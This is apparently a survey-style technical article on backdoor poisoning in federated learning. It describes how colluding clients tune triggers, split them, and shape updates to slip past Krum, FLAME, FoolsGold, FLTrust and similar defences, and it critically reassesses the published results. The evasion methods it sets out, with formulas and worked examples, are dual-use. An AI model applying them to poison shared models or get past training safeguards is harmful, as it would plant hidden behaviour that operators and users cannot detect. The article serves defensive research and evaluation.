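$$\sum_{i \in S}\Big[\ell_{\text{clean}}(w_i) + \ell_{\text{backdoor}}(w_i, g)\Big] + \alpha \sum_{i \in S}\|w_i - w_i^{\text{clean}}\|_2 + \beta \sum_{i,k \in S} \cos(w_i, w_k)$$

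subject to $\|g - g_0\|_2 \le \varphi$. Here $S$ is the set of malicious clients in the round, and $w_i^{\text{clean}}$ is the model that client $i$ gets by training without poisoned data. The tuned trigger may differ from the attacker's original trigger $g_0$ by at most $\varphi$.

The two losses plant the backdoor while preserving ordinary accuracy, so an operator who tests the model on clean data won't notice it. The penalty with weight $\alpha$ counters Krum, the trimmed mean and other rules that look for outlying models or values. It keeps the model near the client's own clean model, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate $\sigma_j$. The resulting model should also be about as far from the honest models as they are from each other, whereas a clamped model is suspiciously close to all of them.

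The penalty with weight $\beta$ is meant to defeat FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. But as written, it compares whole models rather than updates. All models in a round start from the same $w_t$, so they are nearly parallel even when their updates differ. If $w_t$ has length 100 and two updates of length 2 are perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine similarity of the two models is still 0.9996. Lyu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so the penalty can hardly influence training.

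DOPA and other later attacks also tune the trigger. In each round, the attackers first adjust the trigger using the global model they received, then train on examples that carry it. The model then needs to change less to learn the backdoor, which weakens every defence that measures length or distance.

### What the bounds on model change prove

Lyu and colleagues justify the tuning with two theorems about fully connected networks. Both depend on $\varepsilon$, which measures how far a triggered input must still move before a clean model gives the same answer as the backdoored one. If the clean model already assigns triggered inputs to the target class, $\varepsilon$ is zero.

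For layer $k$ with $d_k$ parameters, the upper bound has the form

$$\|w_k^{\text{mal}} - w_{t,k}\|_2 \le C_k\,\varepsilon + 2\eta\sqrt{d_k}\,L + \|w_{t+1,k}^{\text{clean}} - w_{t,k}\|_2$$

where $C_k$ depends on the clean model and the poisoned data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits the size of each gradient entry. The last term is the distance the global model would have moved without an attack. The lower bound is a positive constant times $\varepsilon$, minus a term that vanishes as training converges.

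The lower bound therefore shows that, near convergence, a backdoor with $\varepsilon > 0$ requires some change to the model, and that a better trigger reduces the minimum change. Early in training, the subtracted term can exceed the first term, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

Neither theorem shows that an update will pass a defence, because neither compares the change with the spread of honest updates, so the case for CerP depends on its experiments. The upper bound is also loose. Its middle term does not depend on the trigger, and equals $20L$ for a layer with a million parameters and a learning rate of 0.01. The bound holds only with a stated probability. The formula for its chance of failure multiplies a factor that may grow exponentially with $d_k$ by one that shrinks exponentially only with $\sqrt{d_k}$, so for a large layer the stated probability can fall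 below zero, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

### Thirteen defences and three datasets

Lyu and colleagues tested CerP on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and the LOAN table of loan records, with non-IID data throughout. The server selected 20 clients per round, no more than four of them malicious. The comparison attacks were the clamp from *A Little Is Enough*, the split trigger from *DBA*, and a "Sybil" attack in which all attackers train on the same complete trigger and make no effort to hide. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-100 for eight of the defences:

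| Defence | Sybil (%) | Split trigger (%) | Clamp (%) | CerP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 88.1 | 88.2 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| Bulyan | 87.5 | 5.6 | 37.7 | 99.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.7 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 90.2 |
| Median | 60.3 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 92.3 |
| Geometric median | 73.4 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 81.8 |
| FoolsGold | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 91.5 |
| FLTrust | 77.3 | 63.6 | 5.5 | 94.6 |

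FLTrust weights each update by how closely it agrees with an update that the server trains on its own trusted data. CerP succeeded 90% to 97% of the time against the other five defences, which include adding noise and filtering out unusual updates.

The clamp did badly, which fits the criticism of fixed bounds but does not prove it. No run used identically distributed data for comparison, and with only four attackers the permitted interval is narrow even if the estimate is perfect.

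The Sybil column is harder to reconcile with the paper's argument. Lyu and colleagues write that this attack has difficulty getting past robust aggregation, but on this dataset it succeeded against every rule in the table, even though the attackers did not try to evade them. Against Krum, it came within two points of CerP.

CerP also had side effects. Clean accuracy under Krum was 63.0% with CerP and 70.4% with the clamp, which failed to plant its backdoor. The difference under the trimmed mean was about three points. There are no figures for training without an attacker, so these failed attacks are the nearest baseline.

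The gap was much wider on LOAN. The three older attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time against Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, the median and FoolsGold, while CerP succeeded at least 99.97% of the time against each. Against the geometric median, FLTrust and three noise-based defences, every attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, so CerP had little room to improve on the older attacks.

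Lyu and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without trigger tuning, CerP's success on LOAN fell to 0% against all six rules that had stopped the older attacks. Removing either penalty changed success on LOAN by at most 0.01 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance penalty mattered against Krum. Success was 62.5% without it and 94.8% in a version that kept it but dropped the similarity penalty. Dropping the similarity penalty had little effect against FoolsGold on either dataset, as we would expect from the arithmetic on nearly parallel models.

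Most of the gain on LOAN therefore comes from the trigger rather than from coordination between attackers. As with DOPA, the tuned trigger might fool even a model trained without attackers. Lyu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but their tables include no test of it.

#### The 2025 successor

In a 2025 journal paper, Lian and colleagues extend CerP to CoBA, which they describe as again combining one optimised trigger with constraints on the malicious models. They test it against 15 defences. The attackers control 20 of 100 clients, and the server selects 10 at random each round, which makes coordination harder than if the attackers had a guaranteed place in every round. In about 36% of rounds, the server selects fewer than two malicious clients, leaving no pair of malicious models to keep dissimilar.

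CoBA's reported success rate stayed above 60% after 100 rounds in which only honest clients trained. This is a stronger test of durability than measuring the rate while the attack continues. However, Lian and colleagues found no study in their survey that compares a distributed attack with the most durable single-client attacks on the same schedule, so CoBA's result does not show that collusion makes a backdoor last longer.

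### Shrinking updates while keeping their sum

Attackers can also coordinate without changing the trigger. Averaging depends only on the sum of the updates, so colluders can redistribute their combined update among themselves without affecting the average. Suppose two attackers have trained the updates $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$. Each has length 5, and their sum is $(6, 0)$. If both submit $(3, 0)$ instead, the sum is the same and each length falls to 3.

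The two new updates are identical, which FoolsGold would penalise. The attackers could instead send $(3, 3)$ and $(3, -3)$, which are perpendicular and still add up to $(6, 0)$, but each has length 4.24. In general, $m$ attackers who want a total of length $T$ can send identical updates of length $T/m$ or mutually perpendicular ones of length $T/\sqrt{m}$. With four attackers, the perpendicular updates are twice as long as the identical ones. A server that checks both length and similarity therefore restricts the attackers more than one that checks either alone.

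An attack that Lian and colleagues call IoT CBA preserves the sum in this way. A malicious coordinator adjusts the updates each round, so the attackers need a communication channel and must take part together. All clients participate in every round, and the tests include attacker shares of up to 30%. The tests covered three defences: the geometric median; a rule that reverses the learning step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction; and Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for hidden triggers. Lian and colleagues record which defences the attack was tested against, but not the success rates.

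Preserving the sum of the updates guarantees the same result only if the server adds them with equal weights. Under Krum or a median, two sets of updates with the same sum can produce different results. Shorter malicious updates may still help against such rules, but the backdoor is no longer guaranteed to arrive intact. Checks on the combined update or the finished model do not depend on individual updates, and Lian and colleagues describe these checks as largely untested against attacks that preserve the sum.

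### Pulling towards one shared model

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, describe an attack that needs far fewer clients. In CollaPois, the attacker pools the compromised clients' data and trains one backdoored model $X$ before the attack starts. Whenever the server selects a compromised client $c$, that client skips training and submits

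$$\Delta_c = \psi_c\,(X - w_t)$$

with $\psi_c$ drawn at random, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments. The attackers can also clip these updates to keep their length within the honest range, so the attack still uses a bound, but on length and not on each parameter.

Each attacker's submission points from the current global model towards $X$, while updates from honest clients with different data point in different directions and partly cancel. If the honest updates cancelled completely, attackers who made up 1% of each round would close about 60% of the distance to $X$ in 100 rounds. This rate is idealised because honest updates do not cancel completely, but it shows how a small share of attackers can move the model a long way over many rounds.

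Lai and colleagues derive a minimum share of attackers from the angles between honest updates and the malicious direction. If the angles have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, and $\psi_c$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the share must be at least

$$\frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}$$

The formula is of limited help. With $a + b = 1.9$ and an angle of 57 degrees, it requires about a third of the clients. A share of 1% is enough only if the angle is close to 81 degrees, and above that the result is negative. The formula uses an approximation of the cosine that is poor at large angles. It also counts an attack as successful if it moves the global model closer to $X$ in one round, which does not guarantee a working backdoor.

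The experiments used tweets from 5,600 clients and handwritten characters from 3,400. With 1% of clients compromised and no defence, the attack's average success rate on characters was 91%. On tweets, the rate was 83.3% when clients' data differed most and 79.9% when it differed least. More varied data raised the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points, which is little support for a paper that presents data diversity as the source of the vulnerability.

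The rates on tweets also need a baseline because Lai and colleagues' formula includes test inputs that already belong to the target class. In a balanced two-class task, such as sorting tweets into positive and negative, a model without a backdoor would score about 50%.

CollaPois still reached success rates of up to 92% against a length limit and up to 89% against differential privacy. Krum and the rule that reverses disputed parameters stopped it, but they reduced clean accuracy by about 25% and 62% on average, respectively. Lai and colleagues call these defences effective but impractical.

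Results for smaller shares should be read more cautiously. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the average success rate over all clients was lower, so Lai and colleagues also report results for the quarter of honest clients that the attack affected most, where the rate averaged 86%. They chose this group by adding each client's clean accuracy to its attack success rate, so a high figure partly reflects the selection. The number of attackers is also unclear in one case, because they report 0.5% of 3,400 clients as seven, but it would be 17.

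Varying $\psi_c$ can change only the length of the malicious updates under the formula given by Lai and colleagues, although they say it scatters the angles too. All malicious updates in a round are therefore parallel unless the attackers alter them further. In the tweet experiment, a server selecting 1% of clients would receive two or more malicious updates in only about 11% of rounds, so comparing updates within a round would often reveal nothing. FoolsGold compares clients' update histories across rounds and might do better, but it was not one of the four defences tested.

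### Moving an update to the edge of a filter

Some attacks target one defence's method of measuring updates. FLAME, a backdoor defence from 2022, clips updates to their median length, groups them by direction, and averages only the majority group. Cooperative DBA rotates and scales malicious updates to get past FLAME. The attackers make up four of the ten clients and take part in every round, so the result is weak evidence about a server that selects clients at random from a large population.

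Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, turn evasion into a search. The attacker starts with a malicious update $\Delta^{\text{mal}}$ and moves it towards an average honest update $\bar{\Delta}$:

$$\Delta = \Delta^{\text{mal}} + \gamma\,(\bar{\Delta} - \Delta^{\text{mal}})$$

The update is unchanged at $\gamma = 0$ and has no backdoor left at $\gamma = 1$. The search finds the smallest $\gamma$ at which the update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Against FLAME, the attack measures angles instead of distances. An attacker who cannot see honest updates estimates them from clean training on the compromised clients.

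This condition can allow a much larger deviation than the clamp did. Under the earlier assumption of independent noise with total variance $V$, two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2V}$ apart. A malicious update at distance $r$ from the honest mean is about $\sqrt{r^2 + V}$ from each honest update, so it meets the condition as long as $r$ is no more than about $\sqrt{V}$, five times the $0.2\sqrt{V}$ that Baruch and colleagues used. The limit also adjusts to the spread of each round's updates, so the attacker need not choose it in advance.

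Yang and colleagues planted backdoors under FLAME and two other defences. MDAM has clients smooth their updates over several rounds, then averages the $n-f$ clients that lie closest together. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from past ones and removes clients whose updates keep differing from the predictions. For CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, they report these backdoor success rates, in percent:

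| Attacker share | FLAME, attacker knows neither rule nor honest updates | FLAME, knows both | MDAM, knows neither | MDAM, knows both | FLDetector, knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 65 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 50 | 75 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| 10% | 54 | 79 | 43 | 67 | 72 |
| 20% | 63 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 84 |
| 30% | – | – | 88 | 92 | 89 |

The share of attackers affected MDAM more than their knowledge did. At a 5% share, even the best-informed attacker mostly failed. On Fashion-MNIST, MDAM kept the success rate of every version of the attack to about 1% at shares of 5% and 10%, but at 20% the rate rose to between 45% and 99%. Testing MDAM at only one attacker share could therefore make it look either very effective or ineffective.

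FLAME offered no such protection at small shares, although it was designed specifically to stop backdoors. Accuracy on clean data stayed close to its level without an attack, so the operator would have had little warning.

Yang and colleagues conclude that non-IID data make defence harder, but they base this on comparing datasets that also differ in number of classes and task difficulty. The FLDetector results show the opposite pattern at most attacker shares: with 20% attackers, the backdoor succeeded 73% of the time on the non-IID character dataset and 100% on Fashion-MNIST.

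They also attacked centred clipping, a rule that limits the length of each update, but their aim was only to reduce the model's accuracy. With 10% attackers and a length limit of 10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11%. This shows that updates within a length limit can still do damage, but it is not evidence about backdoors.

### Who ran the tests

The success rates for CerP, CoBA, CollaPois and the search-based attacks come from the teams that proposed these attacks, who also chose the datasets, attacker shares and defence settings. The coding errors described in *BackFed* are another reason to treat these rates with caution.

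Lian and colleagues' overview of defences shows that distributed backdoor attacks have been tested unevenly. FLAME, DeepSight, FreqFed and other defences were evaluated against the original split-trigger attack, but the tests of CoBA and CollaPois that the overview lists come from attack papers. A claim that a defence stops "distributed backdoors" may therefore refer only to split triggers, and anyone choosing a defence should check whether its designers also tested it against attackers who tune the trigger or coordinate their updates.

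## Counting attackers and testing the value of a split trigger

The split trigger in these evaluations comes from Xie and colleagues. On MNIST, the full trigger is four white bars near the top left corner, each one pixel high and four pixels wide. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to some of its training images and labels those images as 2s. No client trains on the full trigger, but the attacker uses all four bars at test time. The method also works on tables. In the LOAN records, three malicious clients split six columns, and each sets its two columns slightly above their usual maximum.

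Splitting the trigger changes the data that malicious clients train on, while clipping limits what they submit afterwards. A client that has trained on one bar of the trigger can still submit an update of any length. In one of Xie and colleagues' two attack schedules, each malicious client multiplied its update by 100 rather than limiting it.

An attacker can have each malicious client train on one piece of the trigger and then limit its update. Xie and colleagues suggested trying this with the method of *A Little Is Enough*, because they had not designed their own attack to pass Krum or Bulyan. Some later attacks split the trigger and also adjust the updates. Lian and colleagues list Cooperative DBA and SATA, which controls the length of updates.

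Combining pieces with the per-parameter clamp would leave fewer malicious clients pushing the median in the same direction for at least some parameters. Baruch and colleagues' calculation of $z$ for the median assumes that all malicious clients send the same value, but clients that train on different pieces will favour different values for those parameters. However, the clients would no longer submit exact copies of one model, which FoolsGold would penalise.

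### The original comparison with one attacker

Xie and colleagues compared four clients, each holding one piece of the trigger, with a single client that trained on the full trigger. They kept the total number of trigger pixels about equal. On MNIST, 20 of the 64 images in a malicious batch carried a trigger. For every 20 images the single client marked with four bars, the four clients together marked 80 with one bar each.

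In one schedule, the malicious clients took part in every round, and the split trigger had the higher attack success rate on all four datasets. In the other, each malicious client attacked only once, with a scaled update. On MNIST, the four pieces of the trigger entered in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker's full trigger entered in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split backdoor still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the single attacker's backdoor.

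Xie and colleagues also concluded that splitting helps an attack evade defences. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the split attack reached 91.55% by round 30, while the single attacker reached only 2.91%. But FoolsGold gave each of the four malicious clients a weight of about 1, the same as the single attacker, so their combined weight was 3.98 against 1.00. On CIFAR-10, three of the four had much lower weights than the single attacker (0.26 to 0.37, against 0.79), but the four together had 1.82. Xie and colleagues attribute the result to this combined weight. This advantage comes from using more clients, so four clients that each used the full trigger might have had it too, unless their similarity lowered their weights.

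With geometric median aggregation on MNIST, the malicious updates were 1.0 to 1.5 from the median in the split attack and 2.6 from it in the single-client attack. The number of attackers may also explain part of this difference, since four malicious clients among ten pull the median towards their own updates. The split attack also did better against Multi-Krum and Bulyan on CIFAR-10, but both attacks did badly against these rules on MNIST and the loan data.

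The schedule with attackers in every round favors the attacker. The four malicious clients are 4% of the population but 40% of each round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, all four take part in about one round in 18,700. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, call a fixed number of attackers per round unrealistic. When they selected clients at random, the split-trigger attack failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, even against plain averaging. They were presenting a rival attack, but their criticism of the schedule does not depend on that.

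Attackers have even less control in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that a split trigger's success there depends on the attackers' positions in the network, which they cannot choose.

### Separating the split from the number of attackers

Lian and colleagues object that the original comparison increased the number of attackers as well as splitting the trigger. The four clients holding pieces of the trigger submit four times as many malicious updates, trained on four times as many poisoned images. None of the nineteen studies in their survey compares a split trigger with the full trigger used by the same attackers.

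Xie and colleagues had partly checked this in an appendix. They let the single attacker submit as often as the whole group did, with a proportionally smaller share of poisoned images each time. The split trigger then did better on the digit and loan datasets but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead divided the single attacker's data into equal parts, the split backdoor again lasted longer.

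To run the missing comparison, Lian and colleagues kept the clients, their data and the order of selection the same across three attacks:

- one malicious client trains on the full trigger
- four malicious clients all train on the full trigger
- four malicious clients train on one piece each

Comparing one attacker with four, all using the full trigger, measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing four attackers who use the full trigger with four who use pieces of it measures the effect of splitting. The second comparison is imperfect because an image poisoned with one piece carries only a quarter of the trigger pixels. Lian and colleagues therefore added a control in which the four clients put the full trigger on a quarter as many images.

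The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server selected 10 at random each round. The attack ran for 200 rounds on an already trained model, without scaled updates, and 100 honest rounds followed. The main datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Later experiments added greyscale CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The total of 875 runs includes 20 that crashed and were replaced with corrected runs.

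These are average attack success rates without a defence, over five random seeds:

| Dataset and network | Time of measurement | One attacker, full trigger (%) | Four attackers, full trigger (%) | Four attackers, pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | End of attack | 51.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 rounds later | 17.2 | 53.2 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | End of attack | 46.3 | 81.1 | 75.4 |
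| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 100 rounds later | 23.7 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | End of attack | 29.9 | 94.4 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 100 rounds later | 19.0 | 79.3 | 25.3 |

Adding attackers raised the success rate with every seed in every configuration where Lian and colleagues measured the effect. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across configurations. The 83.4-point gain comes from a separate test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points.

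Splitting the trigger had a smaller and less consistent effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, split and full triggers were almost equally successful when the attack ended, but the backdoor from the split trigger faded faster.

The Fashion-MNIST rows make splitting the trigger look much worse than using the full trigger, mainly because of how Lian and colleagues tuned the attack. Malicious clients made two passes over their data, the smallest number that worked well for four clients with the full trigger. Six passes worked best for both versions, and with six the split trigger was 0.8 points ahead at the end of the attack and 4.9 points ahead after 100 honest rounds. Across all comparisons where both versions were tuned equally, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

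The single attacker did not get the same retuning, so its 29.9% on Fashion-MNIST may be too low, which would make the 64.6-point gain from adding attackers too high. This matters less on CIFAR-10, where all three attacks used six passes, the largest number tried.

#### Repeating the scaled attack

Lian and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to reproduce the schedule in which each client submits one scaled update. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who submitted once, which agrees with the 2020 claim about persistence. But four clients with the full trigger had a success rate 22.8 points higher than that attacker's. A single attacker who submitted the full trigger four times finished only 6.1 points behind those four clients, and ahead of the split attack.

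Xie and colleagues found the same pattern for CIFAR-10 when they equalised the number of submissions by reducing the share of poisoned images. On MNIST, the split trigger did better in that test. Lian and colleagues did not repeat the scaled attack on MNIST, so the gap between 89% and 21% still lacks a comparison with four full-trigger attackers.

#### Other comparisons with equal numbers

*BackFed* offers some independent support. Dao and colleagues gave every attack 10% of the clients and made the assembled trigger as large as the other attacks' triggers. According to Lian and colleagues, the split trigger was weaker.

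Lyu and colleagues found similar results in 2023, although they did not set out to test splitting. In the earlier CIFAR-100 table, the complete trigger did better than the split one under every rule except Multi-Krum, where the two were about equal. It did better even under FoolsGold, where splitting should help most because clients with different pieces should resemble one another less. However, the split attack may have been weak in that set-up even without a defence.

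Using more combinations of pieces adds little. FCBA, a 2024 attack, splits the trigger into four pieces and gives each of 14 clients a different set of one, two or three. Lian and colleagues found that going from one attacker to 14 with the full trigger raised success by 48.7 to 83.4 points. Giving the 14 clients different sets of pieces raised it by a further 0.2 to 9.1 points.

Overlapping pieces also help the backdoor last longer. When each of four clients trained on two neighbouring pieces, any three clients covered the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10, this backdoor's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than that of a backdoor with separate pieces. It lasted about as long as a backdoor trained on the full trigger, with half as many trigger pixels in each poisoned image.

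### Pieces in the corners

With the bars two or three pixels apart, as in the original layout, the split trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was 9.6 points behind the full trigger after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars eight pixels apart, the split trigger was 3.8 points ahead, and with one bar in each corner it was 16.6 points ahead. Moving the bars to the corners barely changed the success of clients who trained on all four bars, so most of the gain came from training on separated pieces.

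The corner split also beat the full trigger with every seed after 100 honest rounds, by 10.0 points on VGG-11, 18.5 on greyscale CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on GTSRB. GTSRB left little room for improvement because the full trigger already worked very well there.

Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite. In their tests on images, placing the pieces of the trigger in the four corners gave low success rates, both immediately and later. They suspected that convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first, could not recognise a trigger whose parts were so far apart.

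Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Xie and colleagues tested corners with one scaled update per client, while Lian and colleagues let malicious clients attack repeatedly without scaling and did not test corners under the scaled schedule. Network size and training also matter. On the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with only two passes over the malicious data, the corner split was about 63 points behind the full trigger at the end of the attack. Lian and colleagues did not retest it with more passes.

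Moving the bars to the corners changes both their distance from one another and their distance from the edge of the image, so the experiment cannot show which change helps. A defender testing against split triggers should try both layouts, since neither is reliably the harder case.

### Single pieces as triggers

A split trigger might teach the model to respond only when all the pieces appear together. Xie and colleagues found that the full trigger, made of four bars, succeeded more often than any single bar. In their example, the model classified a handwritten 4 correctly with any one bar but as a 2 with all four.

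Lian and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of pieces. For each split-trained model, they divided the success rate of its best single piece by that of the full trigger. The median ratio was 0.86, compared with 0.19 for models trained on the full trigger. In 19 of 60 split-trained models, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. No model passed their strict test for a composite trigger, which required the full trigger to succeed at least 80% of the time and every smaller combination to succeed at most 20% of the time.

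The full trigger still beat the best single piece by a median of 13.2 points, which agrees with the general finding from 2020 that the assembled trigger is strongest. But the digit example is not typical of the models in the later experiments, which had learned several triggers that each worked to some extent. An attacker could use one small bar at test time instead of four.

Lian and colleagues looked at fifteen published papers that evaluate defences against the original split attack, and none measured whether single pieces of the trigger still worked. Four do not state how many clients ran the attack, and eight do not state whether those clients took part in every round or only when selected at random.

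### Results with defences

Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison of full triggers and pieces under four defences. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and the original compact layout, again with four malicious clients among 100:

| Defence | Success, full trigger (%) | Success, pieces (%) | Malicious updates accepted, full trigger (%) | Malicious updates accepted, pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
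| None | 87.0 | 86.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

All three filtering defences accepted a smaller share of updates trained on pieces of the trigger than of updates trained on the full trigger, and the split trigger produced weaker backdoors. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the three defences kept every version below 3%.

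Clipping did much less, even with a strict length limit set at the median length of honest updates. Lian and colleagues had to keep the noise small to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. On Fashion-MNIST with clipping and noise, the split trigger succeeded 2.2% of the time, against 66.2% for the full trigger. The defence may not explain the split trigger's low success, because in the two-pass setting used here it often failed to plant a backdoor even without a defence.

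These figures are weak evidence about clipping attacks, because the malicious clients did not try to disguise their updates. On CIFAR-10 they also made six passes over their data while honest clients made two, which probably made their updates larger and easier to reject. The attackers' share of the clients in each round also matters. It averaged 4% here but was as high as 20% in Lyu and colleagues' tests, where Multi-Krum stopped neither the complete nor the split trigger on CIFAR-100.

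Such tests can be sensitive to programming errors. The first version of the code mistakenly passed the running averages of the network's normalisation layers through the defences along with the trained parameters. After Lian and colleagues corrected this, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%. The table contains the corrected figures.

They did not test FoolsGold or the geometric median, the two aggregation rules that the 2020 claim about evasion was based on, so the original comparison between one attacker and four remains confounded for those rules.

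#### Repairing the finished model

A server can also try to remove a backdoor after training. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images and tried three methods. Fine-tuning on those images had little effect, with or without first pruning inactive parts of the network. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, worked much better but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

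In these tests, it suppressed single pieces along with the full trigger, so the repair did not leave a working piece behind. The layout again made a difference. With ResNet-18 and the compact layout, the split backdoor still succeeded 11.7% of the time and the full one 20.9%. With the bars in the corners, the split backdoor still succeeded 58.4% of the time and the full one 35.4%.

### Limits of the evidence and the case for newer split attacks

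The study by Lian and colleagues is a preprint with only five seeds per configuration. Even if all five differences have the same sign, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect of adding attackers is more convincing than a single test result because it appeared in so many configurations. The evidence for the corner layout's advantage comes from fewer experiments, which Lian and colleagues added after seeing the main results.

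All the triggers in these experiments are small patches on images. The experiments did not include attackers who clip or coordinate their updates, or who optimise the trigger during training. Several newer split attacks do at least one of these things, so the results may not apply to them.

*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) addresses FCBA's need for a large number of malicious clients. Covering every combination of nine trigger pieces requires $2^9 - 2 = 510$ of them, more than five times the size of a 100-client system. SADBA instead spreads a selection of combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has. It also chooses the trigger's position separately for each image, poisons the images expected to contribute most to the backdoor, and makes malicious clients that lag behind train harder. The training loss includes a penalty for looking anomalous, and the clients scale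 their updates before submitting them.

Feng and colleagues report an average 29.7% increase in attack success rate over earlier attacks, with a smaller share of malicious clients. The experiments of Lian and colleagues do not refute this, because none of them included similar changes to placement and training. But Feng and colleagues compare their attack only with model replacement, the original split attack and FCBA. They do not test the full trigger with the same clients, placement and training, so their results cannot show how much splitting the trigger contributes.

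The listed minimum number of malicious clients per 100 is one for SADBA, four for the original attack with four pieces, and 14 for FCBA. These are the numbers needed to assign the trigger pieces, not to reach a given success rate. With only one malicious client, SADBA is no longer a distributed attack because there is no other malicious client to share the trigger with.

The strongest persistence result comes with a heavy loss of accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10 with several hundred clients and the trigger split into nine pieces, SADBA still succeeded about 80% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, against about 12% for the original split attack. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was then only about 20%, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. With a single full-trigger attacker, accuracy was about 42%. A model as inaccurate as SADBA's may assign many images to the target class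 whether or not they carry a trigger, and an operator would be unlikely to deploy it.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SADBA is not fully optimised for strongly non-IID data. They also state that current defences are ineffective against it, but give no success rates for the attack under any defence.

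## Choosing a defence against updates that look normal

Attackers can make their updates as short as honest ones and just as close to the other updates, so a rule that measures only length or distance will accept them. To detect these updates, the server has to check something else, such as the direction of each update or the behaviour of the resulting model. Otherwise it has to limit the effect of the updates it accepts, by adding noise or repairing the model afterwards.

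### Two updates of equal length

Suppose the server trains on a little trusted data and gets the update $g_0 = (2, 0)$. An honest client sends $(1.6, 1.2)$ and a malicious one sends $(-1.2, 1.6)$. Both updates have length 2, so a length limit of 2 leaves them unchanged, and their average is $(0.2, 1.4)$. The cosine similarity to $g_0$ is 0.8 for the honest update and −0.6 for the malicious one, so a server that ignores updates with negative similarity keeps only the honest one.

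The attacker can do better by sending $(1.6, -1.2)$. This update also has length 2 and a cosine of 0.8, so both tests give it the same result as the honest one. The average is now $(1.6, 0)$, because the attacker's update cancels the honest change to the second parameter.

An update of length $M$ whose cosine with the trusted update is $c$ has a part of length $M\sqrt{1-c^2}$ at right angles to the trusted update. This part is 44% of the update's length at a cosine of 0.9, and still 14% at 0.99. It does not affect the score's numerator, so the attacker can point it in any direction at right angles to the trusted update. A model with a million parameters has 999,999 independent directions of this kind.

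### Comparing updates with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, turn the cosine into a weight. The server collects about 100 clean examples, which its own staff can label. In each round it trains the global model on them, as a client would, to get $g_0$. It then rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\dfrac{\|g_0\|_2}{\|\Delta_i\|_2}\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)}$$

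Here $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between client $i$'s update and $g_0$. Clients do no extra work, and the server makes one comparison per client instead of one per pair of clients.

The weights can help an attacker when honest clients' data differ from the trusted data. Suppose nine honest clients each score 0.2, one attacker scores 0.7, and $g_0$ has length 2. The attacker gets 28% of the total weight. The part of its update at right angles to $g_0$ has length 1.43, so with that weight it moves the model by 0.40. With equal weights and a length limit of 2, the attacker could move the model by at most 0.20. The attacker cannot see $g_0$ but can estimate its direction by training honestly on clean data.

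The rescaling also lengthens short updates. If $g_0$ has length 2, the server multiplies a malicious update of length 0.2 by ten. Cao and colleagues justify this by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, but this is not a safe assumption when attackers clip. They also tested a version that only shortens long updates. On digits, its error rate was at most one percentage point higher than the full method's, so leaving short updates alone appears to reduce accuracy only slightly.

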